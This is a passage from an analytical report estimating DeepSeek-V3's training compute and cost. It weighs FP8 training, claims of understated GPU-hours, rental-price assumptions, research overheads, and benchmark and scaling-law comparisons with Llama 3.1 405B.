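Storing or sending a number in FP8 takes half the memory and traffic of a 16-bit format, but eight bits can represent only 256 values. Before a multiplication, the software therefore scales the numbers so that the largest just fits the format's range. If it uses one scale for a whole table and a single entry is far larger than the rest, most of the other entries end up close to zero, where many become indistinguishable.

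DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 consecutive numbers in a token's vector and for each 128 × 128 block of weights, rather than a single scale. An outlier can then reduce precision only within its own group.

Rounding also causes errors when the chip adds up the products. Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of the running sum in FP8 multiplications, and DeepSeek measured errors of up to nearly 2 percent in sums of 4,096 products. Its software therefore moves the partial sum to a different part of the chip after every 128 products and continues the addition there in 32 bits.

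To see whether the remaining errors harmed training, DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models, of about 16 and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens in both FP8 and BF16. The prediction error with FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with BF16, a difference DeepSeek considers within the random variation between training runs. It did not repeat the comparison for V3, which is almost three times the size of the larger test model and was trained on about fifteen times as much text. V3's run without rollbacks is evidence that FP8 was stable at that scale, but it doesn't show how V3 would have performed if trained in BF16.

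FP8 also reduced network traffic, since DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts in 8 bits and returned the results in 16. That lowers the estimated network time from 23 days to about 17 (own calculation), most of which DualPipe could overlap with computation.

FP8 speeds up training by much less than the theoretical doubling over BF16, because much of a sparse model's running time goes to tasks other than multiplication. Nvidia's engineers ran V3's design in both formats on 256 GB200 chips, from the generation after Hopper. Each chip processed 4,020 tokens per second in FP8 and 3,298 in BF16, a gain of 22 percent. If the gain on the H800 was similar, DeepSeek would have needed about 3.2 million GPU-hours to pretrain V3 in BF16 (own calculation).

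### The charge that DeepSeek understated its compute

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of export controls (Fortune, 2025). Sherwood News reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a post about the claim, but added that most such suspicions appeared to be speculation.

Several facts make a good case for the charge that DeepSeek understated its GPU-hours. DeepSeek would have had a strong reason to hide any illegally obtained chips, to protect itself and its suppliers. It probably had far more chips than the 2,048 it named, since SemiAnalysis estimated its fleet at around 50,000 Hopper chips of several types, including about 10,000 H100s. Outsiders can't work out the GPU-hours from the published weights. V3 also seemed too good for its reported compute, because it clearly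 outperformed Llama 3 70B, a dense model trained with about twice as many FLOP.

Epoch AI found the charge implausible and called the reported hours "if anything high" for a model of this design. It questioned why the run had used so many GPU-hours, with the chips reaching less than a quarter of their peak speed. It attributed V3's good results to better methods, many of which Llama 3 70B lacked. The hardware's peak speed supports this view. At the full FP8 peak, pretraining would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, so DeepSeek reported almost six times the physical minimum (own calculation). The chip speed DeepSeek reports is ordinary, and a much higher true total for the same model and text would mean the chips ran much more slowly than that.

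Wang's claim about H100s also has little bearing on the GPU-hours. The H100 and H800 calculate at the same speed, so secretly using H100s would have saved DeepSeek some communication time but would not have changed the count much. Whether DeepSeek owned restricted chips is mainly a question of export law. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* reports that Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules, though Nvidia had sold the chips and so had an interest in saying this. A company can also own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, so the size of DeepSeek's fleet does not show how many chips it used for V3. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the deployment to just over two thousand.

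The hardware check tests only whether the reported GPU-hours fit the reported token count, so it would not detect a report that understated both in proportion. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens in 5.4 million GPU-hours and then reported about half of each, the speed per chip would look the same. Nobody has produced evidence of such a deception, and a company that wanted to conceal its compute could more easily have published no figure, as the closed developers do.

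### What others have measured since

DeepSeek has since released some of the software behind its speed, so others can test it. DeepEP handles the traffic between experts, and DeepGEMM performs the FP8 multiplications with fine-grained scaling. DeepSeek also published profiling data, which record what a chip is doing at each moment. Zhao and colleagues cite these data as evidence that communication and arithmetic overlap when V3 answers users, so the data are only indirect evidence about training.

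The most direct test of the reported GPU-hours comes from Nvidia, whose engineers ran V3's design on 1,024 H100s in FP8, using DeepEP, and reached 1,412 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's timings imply 1,542 (own calculation). At Nvidia's speed, pretraining would have taken 2.91 million GPU-hours, 9 percent more than DeepSeek reported.

Nvidia was slower than DeepSeek, even though it ran its test more than a year later and on chips with faster links. Its test also had perfectly even loads, because the engineers forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens. But Nvidia was testing general-purpose software that has to work for many models, while DeepSeek had written its own for one cluster and had shaped the model to suit it. Nvidia's engineers also say they could not search all the possible settings and may have missed the best ones. These differences easily explain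 a gap of 9 percent, but they would not easily explain a hidden factor of two or three.

The table compares speeds while training is running, in trillions of FLOP/s per chip. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba that Nvidia's engineers used as a second test. The small dense run is from *Deep Ignorance*. The last two columns are partly this report's own calculations.

| Run | Chips | Main format | Speed per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of peak for the format |
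|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense run | 128 H100 | BF16 | 558 | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, dense | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B, MoE | 256 H100 | BF16 | 320 | 32% | 32% |
| V3's design, Nvidia's test | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | FP8 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Beam, MoE | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 473 | 21% | 21% |

Dense models use a larger share of a chip's peak speed than sparse ones, and small clusters use a larger share than large ones. In BF16, the sparse Qwen3 reached 32 percent of the H100's peak on 256 chips, while the dense Llama reached 41 percent even on 16,384. V3's design comes close to Llama's speed only when it uses FP8.

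Reflection's Beam is the closest match to DeepSeek-V3 that another company has trained and fully documented. It has 501 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters, with 256 experts per layer, of which 8 process each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The 6-FLOP rule gives 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP, within 2 percent of V3's total. Training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. That is a fifth more than DeepSeek reported for pretraining, although each GB300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H800 (own calculation).

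Reflection's 3.2 million hours are weak evidence that DeepSeek's figure is too low, because they include interruptions and 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work, and because Reflection trained in BF16 rather than FP8. Its chips also spent much of their time below full speed. After each of 103 restarts, they typically needed 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of their normal rate, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had recovered. Nvidia's engineers ran V3's design in FP8 on 256 chips of the same type and processed 4,730 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, V3's pretraining would take about 870,000 GPU-hours (own calculation), though a short benchmark avoids most of the problems of a long run on thousands of chips.

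## Pricing the run and adding what the 5.6 million dollars leaves out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hour count is consistent with what the chips could do, but DeepSeek gives no source for the price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assigns $5.328 million to pretraining, $238,000 to context extension and $10,000 to post-training.

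DeepSeek probably never paid anyone the 5.6 million dollars. According to SemiAnalysis, the company mostly runs its own data centres. If so, the rate of 2 dollars per chip-hour is an estimate of what an hour on one of its own chips was worth.

### Whether 2 dollars is a fair price

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what two other Chinese companies had spent on training. They assumed that H800 time cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, with a one-in-five chance that the true price lay outside that range. At those prices, V3's run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million (own calculation).

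A more recent retail price also falls within the range. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RunPod, a chip rental company, charged $2.49 to $2.69 per hour for an H100 on 28 April 2026. At those rates, V3's run would cost $6.9 to $7.5 million (own calculation).

List prices tend to overstate what large developers pay, because most of them own their chips or negotiate private rates. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore calculated an owner's cost from the value that the hardware loses during a run:

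1. They start from the purchase price of a chip, including its share of the server and the network.
2. They reduce it by about 28 percent for each year between the chip's release and the start of training, because newer chips make older ones less valuable.
3. They multiply the remaining value by 0.32, the rate at which it falls per year, and divide by the 8,760 hours in a year. The result is the loss in value per GPU-hour.
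4. They multiply that loss by the GPU-hours of the run and add the electricity.

A chip that costs $40,000 with its server and network and has been on the market for a year loses about $1.07 of its value an hour. Electricity makes up roughly a tenth of the total cost in Cottier and colleagues' data, which brings the hourly cost to about $1.20 (own calculation, with an assumed purchase price). At that rate, V3's run would have cost an owner $3.3 million. This method leaves out the building, the technicians and a rental company's profit, so its result should be lower than a rental price. In Cottier and colleagues' sample, costs based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average. DeepSeek's $2 an hour is therefore a reasonable middle value, and a different choice would change the total by a few million dollars at most.

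### Llama at the same price

At $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours cost $61.7 million, or 11 times as much as V3's (own calculation). The ratio is the same at any hourly price, as long as V3's H800s and Llama's H100s are priced equally. If the H800 cost $1.50 because of its slower links and the H100 cost $2, the ratio would be almost 15. If scarcity in China raised the H800's price to $3, it would be about 7.

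Published estimates for Llama are much higher. HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey from Stanford University, puts its training cost at $170 million, which HAI and Epoch AI estimated from cloud rental prices. That works out to about $5.51 for each of Meta's GPU-hours. In the same chapter, HAI says that V3 reportedly cost about $6 million, a figure that assumes $2 an hour. By these figures, Llama cost about 30 times as much as V3, but almost two thirds of that apparent gap comes from the different hourly prices. The table applies each price to both models (own calculation).

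| Price per GPU-hour | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 (an owner's hardware and electricity) | $3.3 million | $37 million | 11 |
| $1.50 | $4.2 million | $46 million | 11 |
| $2.00 (DeepSeek's assumption) | $5.6 million | $62 million | 11 |
| $3.00 | $8.4 million | $93 million | 11 |
| $5.51 (implied by the $170 million estimate) | $15.4 million | $170 million | 11 |
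| $2.00 for V3, $5.51 for Llama | $5.6 million | $170 million | 30 |

HAI adds in a footnote that some reports dispute V3's cost because it omits salaries, capital spending and research. The $170 million for Llama also omits salaries and research, so the objection applies equally to both figures.

The accounting method can change a model's estimated cost far more than this. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used up $40 million worth of hardware and electricity, and that buying the hardware cost about $800 million. HAI's estimate from cloud prices is $79 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that training cost more than $100 million. GPT-4 was 7 to 143 times as expensive as V3, depending on which of these figures is compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million (own calculation).

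The best evidence on the cost of the closed models that DeepSeek compared with V3 is a remark by Amodei. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and that its training involved no larger or more expensive model. If he meant 20 to 40 million dollars, Sonnet cost roughly 4 to 7 times as much as V3 (own calculation). He would not give an exact number and did not say how he had priced the chips, and as the head of a competitor he had a reason to make the gap look small. But even a figure several times higher would be far below the billions of dollars in company-wide investment that news reports compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

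### The experiments that DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains the same model with and without one feature to find out what that feature contributes. The technical report describes three sets of these experiments in enough detail to estimate their compute.

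DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction, its method for balancing the load on the experts, and training in FP8. Each time it trained a pair of small models and a pair of large ones, with and without the feature. The small models had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large ones had 20.9 billion active parameters and trained on 540 billion, 578 billion and about 900 billion tokens respectively. For the large pair in the first test, the 6-FLOP rule gives

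2 × 6 × 20.9 billion × 540 billion ≈ 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP

The same calculation for all six pairs gives the following totals, in units of 10^23 FLOP (own calculation):

| Experiment | Small pair | Large pair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 0.38 | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Load balancing | 0.38 | 1.45 | 1.83 |
| FP8 against BF16 | 0.38 | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| Total | 1.15 | 5.06 | 6.21 |

These twelve runs took about 19 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining. At the speed of V3's run, they would have needed about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost another $1 million. The estimate is rough because DeepSeek gives only the total sizes of the models in the FP8 test, so the calculation assumes that they had the same design as the others. DeepSeek may also have used one run in more than one comparison, which would lower the total.

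Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did a similar count for the research behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He also arrived at 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek's experiments with multi-token prediction. His list adds four earlier DeepSeek projects that V3 drew on:

- 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP for the attention design, which reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text
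- 1.19 × 10^23 for the expert layers
- 0.86 × 10^23 for a method of training the model to fill in missing passages
- 0.03 × 10^23 for the first tests of the load-balancing method

The published experiments and the twelve runs together come to about 10^24 FLOP, or 30 percent of V3's pretraining compute (own calculation). Including them would raise the cost from $5.6 million to a little over $7 million.

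Barnett calls his counts a lower bound on the compute used, because researchers rarely publish failed experiments. The V3 report does mention one failure. When DeepSeek tried a coarser way of scaling the FP8 numbers in the backward pass, a model with 16 billion total parameters stopped learning properly in a run of about 300 billion tokens. If that model also had the small design, the run used about 0.1 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining (own calculation), but nobody outside the company knows how many other failed runs there were.

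DeepSeek also saved money by using research that others had paid for. Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from DeepSeek. Multi-token prediction goes back to a Meta paper. Barnett estimates that the experiments for that paper took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as DeepSeek's own tests of the idea. Even a full account of DeepSeek's spending would leave out Meta's compute.

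### Estimates of all the research compute

Outsiders have to estimate the compute used in DeepSeek's unpublished experiments from other developers' practices. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, estimated that V3's pretraining experiments used 2 to 4 times the reported compute. He based this on laboratories' common practice of training thousands of small models, of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, to find out which ideas are worth trying at a larger scale. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for a single release.

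Lambert shows no calculation and does not make clear whether his multiple includes the final run. If it does, V3's pretraining research and final run together cost $11 to $22 million; if not, they cost $17 to $28 million (own calculation). Cottier and colleagues used a similar but wider range for four other models, assuming that all the compute for a model's development, including the final run, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run alone. They derived this range from information about three older models and Meta's computing infrastructure. For V3, it would mean $7 to $22 million.

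Newer evidence suggests larger multiples. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the share of that spending that went to the final runs behind each company's released models, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table applies each share to V3's $5.576 million (own calculation).

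| Company | Research compute spending in about a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied research compute for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $45 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $25 million |

The range of $25 to $58 million is only a rough guide, because it rests on loose estimates for just three companies. Denain and Wu had to assume an hourly price and a level of chip efficiency, and at the extremes those two assumptions alone change the estimated cost of a run nearly fivefold. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12 percent, which would put V3's figure at about $46 million.

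The shares also describe a company's whole year, not a single model. DeepSeek worked on several models in 2024, and dividing V3's cost by a share assumes that each model's research cost was proportional to the cost of its final run. This is especially doubtful for V3, because a company that learns to train cheaply doesn't necessarily do less research, so its final runs can take up a smaller share of its spending. If DeepSeek spent as much per year on research compute as MiniMax or Z.ai, V3's run accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of that spending (own calculation). On the other hand, DeepSeek's share might be high because companies behind the frontier can copy what others have found to work and skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

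They also point out that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, between experiments or after a crash, so a company that spends ten times as much on research as on final runs performs fewer than ten times as many operations for research.

Meta must have had research costs as well. Applying the same three shares to Llama's $61.7 million gives $270 to $640 million (own calculation), and the ratio between the two models stays at 11. Nobody has published Meta's actual share, so the ratio for research compute could be higher or lower. Including research costs for V3 but not for Llama would make the gap seem to disappear.

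### R1 and the other models that supplied training data

The $5.576 million covers only what DeepSeek calls the "official training" of V3, and presumably leaves out the training of the other DeepSeek models that wrote much of V3's post-training data. An internal model from the R1 series supplied the reasoning examples, and specialised models that DeepSeek trained for fields such as mathematics and code produced the final versions. DeepSeek-V2.5 answered other kinds of request, and human annotators checked its answers.

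Generating the collection's 1.5 million examples was cheap. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed for a similar collection that DeepSeek used for R1, they totaled 12 billion tokens. At $1.10 per million tokens, DeepSeek's full retail price for V3's output, they would cost about $13,000. Even if DeepSeek generated ten answers for each one it kept, the cost would be about $130,000 (own calculation).

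Training the internal R1 model cost more, but DeepSeek has not said how much. The $294,000 that Guo and colleagues reported in Nature is for the released R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, so it cannot have been part of V3's cost. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the chip time:

- 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, to train R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason by trial and error alone.
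- The same 512 chips ran for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, to train R1 itself.
- Preparing the example answers took 5,000 GPU-hours.

The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of V3's (own calculation), or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Like V3's price, the $294,000 excludes the preliminary work, which included experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

Before DeepSeek published this figure, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than three times the published figure. Epoch AI had to guess how many questions the model attempted at each step and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in its estimate. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had withheld the number because it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. The published figure implies 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained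 V3. Because DeepSeek reported it, the figure cannot settle whether SemiAnalysis was right, but it does not support the claim.

The costs of DeepSeek-V2 and the company's other earlier models are harder to assign. V3 inherited its attention design and expert layers from V2, and without V2, DeepSeek would have had to test both at scale first. But V2 was also a finished model that people used. A consistent comparison that includes V2's training in V3's cost would also include the training of Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models in the cost of Llama 3.1.

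### Staff, chips and the company as a whole

DeepSeek's price also leaves out salaries. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost, including equity. Cottier and colleagues typically assumed that each contributor named on the paper worked on the model a fifth of full time, and that a full-time researcher cost $330,000 a year. Interconnects counts 139 technical authors on the V3 paper. Under the same assumptions, one year of their work on V3 would cost about $9 million (own calculation), more than the price of the final run. However, the pay figures are based on data that include Google's salaries, and DeepSeek's average pay is unknown. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek has allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

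The largest sums in the debate concern the company's chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers for the roughly 50,000 Hopper chips it attributes to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion, and that operating them cost another $944 million over a period it does not specify. Elsewhere in the article, it says only that it is confident DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. It introduces several of these figures with "we believe" and refers readers to a model of the chip market that it sells. The public part of the article cites no invoices, customs records or company accounts.

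The estimate of 50,000 chips seems to have come largely from one firm, SemiAnalysis, so other people's estimates add little independent support. Amodei repeated the figure, said he could not be certain of it, and guessed that the chips had cost about $1 billion. He took the mix of chip types from SemiAnalysis. Lambert gave a range equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older and slower chip, and took the upper end from Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article.

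Even if the $1.6 billion estimate is right, it covers more than V3. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and finances it, and the two companies use them for trading, answering users' questions and research as well as training. About 20,000 of the chips were H800s and H100s, according to SemiAnalysis. That many chips provide 175 million GPU-hours a year, worth $350 million at $2 each, and V3's training used 1.6 percent of those hours (own calculation).

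A rental price has to cover the chips, the electricity and the building, so SemiAnalysis is mistaken when it also objects that DeepSeek's price for the run excludes the cost of owning the hardware. Adding the price of the servers would count the hardware twice. Judging by SemiAnalysis's own figures, DeepSeek's assumed rental price may even have been high. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million together cover four years of continuous use, an hour on one of the 50,000 chips costs about $1.45 (own calculation). That average includes H20s, a slower chip made for China, so an hour on an H800 could cost more.

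Lambert estimated that a year of operations cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million, with computing alone at hundreds of millions. He warned that he knew little about business costs in China, and he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips. His estimate is a useful order of magnitude for the whole laboratory, but it covers every model and service DeepSeek worked on that year.

### Which figure answers which question

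The right cost figure depends on the question, so the table lists each cost for V3 and, where possible, the equivalent for Meta. Some of the Meta figures are this report's own calculations. The cluster price assumes $32,000 per chip, which is SemiAnalysis's total server cost divided by its number of chips.

| Question | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost the developer to repeat the final run? | $5.6 million | $62 million |
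| What would the chips for that run cost to buy? | $66 million | $520 million |
| What did the computing for the model's development cost? | perhaps $25–58 million | perhaps $270–640 million |
| What does it cost to run the laboratory for a year? | perhaps $500 million | unknown |

The cost of the final run is the best of these figures for the comparison with Llama. It means the same thing for both models, it depends on numbers that both developers published, and outsiders can check it against the hardware. Research costs don't belong to a single model, because a company uses the same experiments for several models and can divide the expense among them however it likes. They also don't measure training efficiency, since a developer that ran twice as many experiments would appear to have a less efficient model even if the final run was identical.

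Lambert accepts that the final run is a useful measure of efficiency, but calls it "deceptive" to present its market price as the cost of the model. This criticism fairly applies to much of the news coverage, but less to DeepSeek, which stated the exclusions next to the figure. Lambert later added that statement to his article and explained that he had mainly been criticizing the public's reaction.

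The 5.6 million dollar figure also understates what a newcomer would have to pay. Willison's conclusion that a developer could now train a frontier model for less than 6 million dollars holds only for a developer who already has DeepSeek's training text, its software and its engineers' experience. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed report, but not the training text. A newcomer would also need to rent or buy some 2,000 connected chips and budget for a failed run, which DeepSeek's figure does not include.

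A newcomer would still not have to repeat all of DeepSeek's research. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek's report described the expert sizes, number formats and schedules that had worked at full scale. A well-equipped laboratory that read it in December 2024 would probably have spent between $5.6 million, the cost of the run, and the tens of millions for the whole development to build a comparable model. Lambert expected the price of a model as good as V3 to fall to about $5.5 million for everyone within a few years.

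## Testing whether the two models are equally capable

V3 took about a tenth of Llama's training compute, but that ratio measures efficiency only if the two models are equally capable. If V3 is weaker, Meta could also have used less compute by training a weaker model. The ratio understates DeepSeek's efficiency gain if V3 is stronger.

### Why base models and chat models need separate comparisons

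A base model only continues text, so researchers usually test it by putting a few solved examples before each question. A chat model can follow instructions directly.

Post-training took less than 0.2 percent of V3's chip time but raised its scores considerably. V3's base model solved 61.6 percent of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, and its chat model solved 90.2 percent of a subset called MATH-500. Comparing one company's chat model with the other's base model would therefore mix the effects of post-training with those of pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects, V3's chat model is 23 points ahead of Llama's base model but only 2.6 points ahead of Llama's chat model.

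Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's training compute went into pretraining, so its efficiency is best judged by comparing base models. DeepSeek also claims that V3 is comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing that claim means comparing chat models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind those two.

### DeepSeek's tests of the base models

DeepSeek tested several base models with its own software, using the same settings for each. The table shows some of the results from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, including those for Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 72B. Scores are percentages except in the last row.

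| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| C-Eval | exam questions in Chinese | 90.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 88.9 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| TriviaQA | recalling facts | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
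| NaturalQuestions | recalling facts | 40.0 | 41.5 | 33.2 |
| RACE-High | reading comprehension | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Pile | predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |

DeepSeek used 31 benchmarks besides the Pile. V3 leads Llama on 20 of them, Llama leads on 5, and the other 6 differ by no more than 0.3 points, which DeepSeek counts as a tie (own count). V3 leads on all nine mathematics and code benchmarks. The two models are about level at recalling facts and judging what is plausible.

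Some of these results are poor evidence about efficiency. V3's large lead in Chinese partly reflects DeepSeek's decision to devote more of its training tokens to Chinese knowledge. Llama's lead on RACE-High can't be converted into a difference in compute, because RACE scores don't respond to training compute. In Meta's tests, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 59.0 on RACE, while the 405-billion one, trained with nearly five times the compute, scored 58.1. DeepSeek's older and smaller V2 also did slightly better on RACE-High than V3.

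### What other testers found

Meta mostly reports higher scores for the Llama base model than DeepSeek does. Meta's figures are 61.6 on MMLU-Pro, 53.8 on MATH and 61.0 on HumanEval. Using Meta's scores for Llama and DeepSeek's for V3, V3's lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 2.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 12.6 to 7.8 on MATH. This comparison is probably unfair to V3, which might also have scored higher if tested with Meta's software.

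The scoring method may explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek scored MMLU-Pro, a benchmark designed around reasoning, by comparing the probabilities that a base model gave to the answer options, so the model could not work through a question in writing first.

Alibaba also tested V3, and its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 59.8 for V3 on MMLU-Pro, almost 5 points lower than in DeepSeek's tests. Qwen2.5 72B scored 58.1, nearly the same as in DeepSeek's tests, so V3's lead over Qwen falls from 6.1 points to 1.8. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek, so its tests aren't neutral either. But V3 and Llama both scored several points higher on MMLU-Pro in their own developer's tests than in a competitor's, so a lead of a few points on that benchmark is weak evidence that one model is more capable.

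Chance is a smaller problem, except on HumanEval, which has so few tasks that Meta gives Llama's score a margin of 7.5 points either way. On MATH the margin is 1.4 points, and V3's lead is much larger than that whichever Llama score is used. V3's base model is therefore very probably better at mathematics, and at least as good on exam questions.

### Training data and contamination

V3's advantage in mathematics may come partly from its pretraining text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text came from web pages and e-books and contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also included answers written by OpenAI's models. Devoting more of the training text to certain subjects raises a model's scores in those subjects without necessarily making it better overall, and mathematics and code account for nine of the 31 benchmarks.

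Contamination is a more serious worry. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, so a model may have seen them, with their answers, during training. Meta searched its training text for runs of eight tokens that also occur in the benchmarks, then compared Llama's score on each whole benchmark with its score on the questions without such overlaps. By this measure, contamination raised the 405-billion-parameter model's score by 14 points on HellaSwag and 8 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Llama is level with V3 on HellaSwag and slightly ahead on PIQA. Meta found no benefit from contamination on MATH, and the method gave no usable estimate for MMLU-Pro or HumanEval.

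DeepSeek's technical report contains no comparable analysis. V3 also came out five months after Llama, which left more time for discussions of the benchmarks to spread over the web. LiveCodeBench offers a partial check, because DeepSeek used only programming questions published between August and November 2024, after Llama's release. V3's base model solved 19.4 percent of them and Llama's 15.5 percent. Llama's training data cannot include these questions, but V3's might include a few, since DeepSeek did not release V3 until December.

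DeepSeek acknowledges that optimising for a fixed set of benchmarks can create a misleading impression of what a model can do, and it plans to research better methods of evaluation.

### Converting the text-prediction gap into compute

Text prediction is harder to optimise for than an exam, and it is what pretraining directly trains a model to do. A model can improve much more on one than on the other. When DeepSeek added multi-token prediction to its larger test model, the model's HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7 percent, but its prediction of the Pile hardly changed (0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte).

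The Pile is a public collection of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. To score a model on its test portion, the tester takes the probability the model gave each token, based on the text before it, and converts it into bits. The lower the probability, the more bits the token adds. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

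V3's 0.548 is 1.1 percent higher than Llama's 0.542, so V3 predicts the text slightly worse. Even a small difference can take a lot of compute to remove. A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training text, gives a rough estimate of how much.

The best-known such law comes from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model in 2022, for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 dense models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. Most of the misfit came from rounding in the published numbers, and the rest arose because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

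*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

where *L* is the prediction error, called the loss, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The first number is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

For a dense model with Llama's loss and another with a loss 1.1 percent higher, the conversion works as follows (own calculation):

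1. With Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8172 + 0.0443 + 0.0311 = 1.8926. The reducible part, which more compute can lower, is only 0.0754.
2. A loss 1.1 percent higher means an extra 0.0210. The irreducible loss stays the same, so the whole increase falls on the reducible part, which rises to 0.0964, or by 28 percent.
3. If a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the reducible part is proportional to *C*^−0.178, where *C* is training compute. The exponent follows from the two in the formula: 0.3478 × 0.3658 ÷ (0.3478 + 0.3658).
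4. For the reducible part to be 28 percent larger, compute has to be smaller by a factor of 1.28^(1/0.178), or about 4.

By this calculation, Meta could have matched V3's prediction of the Pile with a quarter of the compute it used, or about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, so it would be about 3 times as efficient as Meta, rather than 11 times.

### How far the result depends on the scaling law

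The factor of 4 in compute is very sensitive to error because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues give the irreducible loss a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the 0.021 gap between the models. If Llama's total loss stays the same, the factor falls to 2.8 when the irreducible loss is one standard error lower and rises to 8.4 when it is one standard error higher. Even rounding the two Pile scores to three decimals leaves a range of 3.2 to 4.8 (own calculation).

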